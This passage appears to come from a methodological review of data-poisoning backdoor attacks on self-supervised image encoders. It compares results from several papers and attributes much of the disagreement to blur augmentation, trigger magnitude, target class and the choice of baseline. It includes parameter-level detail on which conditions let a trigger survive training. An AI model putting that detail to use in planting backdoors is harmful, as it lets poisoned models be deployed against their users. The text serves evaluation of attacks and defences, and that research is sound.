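Clean accuracy is also a poor measure of the encoder when the classifiers differ this much. Li and colleagues trained theirs on 50 labelled images per class, while Sun and colleagues compared each test image with its nearest neighbours in the entire clean training set, which has 5,000 images per class on CIFAR-10. The same encoder would probably score higher with a hundred times as many labels, so some of the ten-point gap may come from the extra labels rather than from how the encoder was trained.

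Differences in code are unlikely to explain the gap for SimCLR and BYOL because, according to the paper's appendix, both programs follow the public CTRL code. Only the SimSiam program comes from another project. Different settings are a more likely cause, and one known difference is the constant $\tau$ in SimCLR's loss, which was 0.2 in Sun and colleagues' preliminary experiment and 0.5 in the CTRL paper.

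When they raised $\tau$ from 0.2 to 0.5, the success rate of their own optimised trigger increased from 91.3% to 95.5%, and 0.8 gave 96.8%. (The paper appears to have printed these results in the wrong table, since the figures there for 0.2 exactly match the default result and the MoCo comparison appears where the $\tau$ results should be.) The direction of the effect fits the gap between the two papers, and the effect might be larger on a weaker trigger. But $\tau$ can't explain why the success rate on CIFAR-10 also fell by 38 points for BYOL, which has no $\tau$.

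In another of their tests, increasing the batch size from 256 to 1,024 raised clean accuracy from 86.1% to 90.9%. The optimised trigger's success rate stayed between 89% and 91%, so the more accurate encoder was no safer, at least against that trigger.

### Blur explains the results near zero

Sun and colleagues also tested whether augmentation damages triggers, training SimSiam on ImageNet-100 with "nautilus" as the target class. They only added blur to the usual four augmentations, though they describe the test as covering different combinations.

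| Trigger | Success rate, no blur | Success rate, blur | Clean accuracy, no blur | Clean accuracy, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 35.62% | 1.04% | 73.68% | 71.04% |
| Sun and colleagues' optimised trigger | 98.58% | 99.13% | 74.01% | 72.98% |

With blur, CTRL's success rate was practically that of an unpoisoned encoder, 1.03%.

*Noisy Alignment* gives a second comparison within a single set-up, on CIFAR-10. Blurring each view with probability 0.5 and a $\sigma$ between 0.1 and 2 lowered CTRL's success rate by 54 to 59 points on SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam, and from 40.1% to 11.2% on MoCo v2. Three groups, including Satpathy and colleagues, have now found a large drop after adding only blur, and no other explanation for the differences between papers has this kind of evidence.

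The three groups report different effects of blur on clean accuracy. Blur raised it by two to three points on CIFAR-10 in *Noisy Alignment*, in line with the gains Satpathy and colleagues measured, but lowered it by one to three points in Sun and colleagues' ImageNet-100 test. Whether blur can defend a model without lowering clean accuracy may therefore depend on the dataset.

The attack also survived blur better on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet-100. On CIFAR-10, SimCLR encoders trained with blur still sent 22% of triggered images to the target class in *Noisy Alignment* and 36% in Satpathy and colleagues' tests, against a chance rate of 10%. On ImageNet-100, only BYOL stayed clearly above chance, at 4.7%. The *Noisy Alignment* recipe for BYOL removes colour from 10% of views instead of 20%, so both views are unblurred and in colour in 20% of pairs instead of 16%. That could have helped the ripple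 a little, although the two methods differ in many other ways.

*Noisy Alignment* attributes the weak ImageNet-100 results to invisible triggers being sensitive to augmentation on a larger dataset. However, it includes no ImageNet-100 encoder trained without blur, so its results can't show whether the dataset or the blur was responsible. Sun and colleagues' test points to the blur, at least for SimSiam, because CTRL succeeded on more than a third of ImageNet-100 images until they added it.

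Even when the success rate is near chance, the ripple can disturb the encoder's features without moving them towards the target. On CIFAR-10, the blurred MoCo v2 encoder classified 82.3% of clean images correctly but only 63.7% of triggered ones, and it assigned just 11.2% of the triggered images to the target class. Part of this drop in accuracy may come from the ripple acting as ordinary noise, but the paper gives no matching figure for an unpoisoned encoder to test this. On ImageNet-100, the same method classified 67.6% of images correctly with or without the ripple.

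### Whether blur could also explain the CIFAR-10 gap

Li and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both list CIFAR-10 recipes without blur, but Sun and colleagues' results resemble those of encoders trained with it. Their SimCLR and BYOL encoders had clean accuracies of 89.8% and 91.3% and success rates of 32% and 24%. With blur, Satpathy and colleagues measured clean accuracies of 89.4% and 90.5% and success rates of 36% and 19%. The appendix is also confusing on this point because its text refers to the same program listing for the recipes with and without blur.

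The CIFAR-100 results make an accidental blur step less likely, although one would explain the CIFAR-10 gap. On CIFAR-100, CTRL succeeded 54% to 86% of the time in Sun and colleagues' runs and 15% to 41% in Satpathy and colleagues' runs with blur. Sun and colleagues poisoned two and a half times as many images, which might explain part of that difference. The resemblance on CIFAR-10 could also be a coincidence, and it is weak for SimSiam, where the success rates were 35% and 16%.

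### Training length and the classifier

Long training doesn't seem to explain Sun and colleagues' low SimCLR figure after 800 epochs. Satpathy and colleagues also trained for 800 epochs without blur, and CTRL succeeded 84% of the time on SimCLR. Li and colleagues' longer BYOL runs had higher success rates than their main one. *Noisy Alignment* reports success rates of 68% to 81% after only 300 epochs, although probably with far more poisoned images.

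The measured success rate may still depend on when in training it is taken. *Noisy Alignment* reports that CorruptEncoder, an attack that places a visible trigger and a target object on a background picture, reached 60% to 80% success within the first 50 to 100 epochs on ImageNet-100 and then often declined. It describes a comparable trend for CTRL. It suggests that the success rate falls because features spread out late in training, the same uniformity effect that Sun and colleagues propose. The main results in *Noisy Alignment* come from the end of training, and reporting the peak instead would give a higher figure for the same run. But in Sun and colleagues' SimCLR run, the triggered images did not come close to the target class at any epoch, so stopping earlier would not have produced a rate near 85%.

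The classifier can be ruled out as the cause on similar grounds. Satpathy and colleagues used nearest neighbours, as Sun and colleagues did, and still measured 59% to 91% on CIFAR-10. *Noisy Alignment* uses a linear classifier and, without blur, gets results close to those Li and colleagues got with a two-layer classifier. The choice of classifier may shift the success rate by a few points, but all three kinds have given high rates for CTRL on CIFAR-10.

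### Trigger strength at test time

Sun and colleagues don't report the trigger magnitude they used on test images, which is a more serious problem. Without doubling CTRL's magnitude for the test images, Li and colleagues got two conflicting results, 36% and 67%. If Sun and colleagues didn't double it either, that alone could explain their 32% on SimCLR if the 36% result is right, but the 67% result would leave most of the gap unexplained.

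Sun and colleagues write that they strictly followed the official CTRL program, which suggests that they kept its default strengths. A weaker test trigger should also have lowered the success rates on the other datasets, but the averages there rose. The available figures aren't enough to settle the question, but testing one stored encoder at magnitudes 50 and 100 would settle it without new training.

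Image size may also affect the results on ImageNet-100. Li and colleagues added the pattern in blocks 32 pixels wide. If another group used images 224 pixels wide and applied the transform to the whole image, the same magnitude would change each pixel by only a seventh as much, and the waves would be seven times as long. A blur with $\sigma = 2$ would then leave 84% of the pattern's coarser wave and 47% of its finer wave. CTRL failed completely under blur, which suggests that Sun and colleagues kept the small blocks, and therefore the shorter waves, whatever the size of their images.

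### Target class and chance

Sun and colleagues targeted only one class per dataset: "truck" in CIFAR-10, "apple" in CIFAR-100 and "nautilus" in ImageNet-100. We therefore can't tell from their results how much the choice of class affects the success rate. The effect could be large, since the patch attack's success varied widely between targets.

*Noisy Alignment* and *DEFUSE* report success rates of 31.6% and 87.2% for Sun and colleagues' optimised trigger, despite nearly identical experiments. Both used SimSiam with a ResNet-18 encoder, 300 epochs, blur and 650 poisoned ImageNet-100 images, and both encoders had a clean accuracy of 65.7%. The gap may come from a different target class, which was "lorikeet" in *DEFUSE*, or from a difference in how the groups made the trigger. At 56 points, it is larger than the CIFAR-10 gap for any of CTRL's three methods. Without repeated runs on several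 classes, a single success rate is weak evidence of an attack's typical strength.

### What the baseline does to a comparison

Papers that propose a new attack usually compare it with CTRL, and the training recipe can decide how CTRL ranks. In *Noisy Alignment*, a visible patch succeeded on 40.1% of CIFAR-10 images with BYOL. CTRL scored 13.4% with blur and 67.9% without it, so blur alone can move it from well above the patch to well below. The patch figure comes from training with blur, but Satpathy and colleagues found that blur hardly affects patches on CIFAR-10.

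An unpoisoned encoder is just as important a baseline. Sun and colleagues' optimised trigger had a success rate of 85% to 95% on CIFAR-10 in their tests and about 99% in *Noisy Alignment*. But *Noisy Alignment* reports that the same trigger sent 80% to 90% of images to the target class on encoders trained without poisoned images. The trigger seems to contain features of the target class, so most of its success there doesn't depend on a backdoor. Subtracting the clean encoders' rates leaves only 9 to 18 percentage points. CTRL's ripple doesn't have this advantage on clean encoders.

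*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to remove backdoors from a finished model and tests it against two self-supervised attacks, including CTRL on SimCLR. It counts a defence as successful when the attack's success rate falls below 15%. In *Noisy Alignment*, success rates were already below 15% for three of the four CIFAR-10 encoders trained with blur and no added defence, and 22% for the fourth, SimCLR. Readers therefore need to know the success rate before the defence, and the augmentations used in training, to judge how much the defence achieved.
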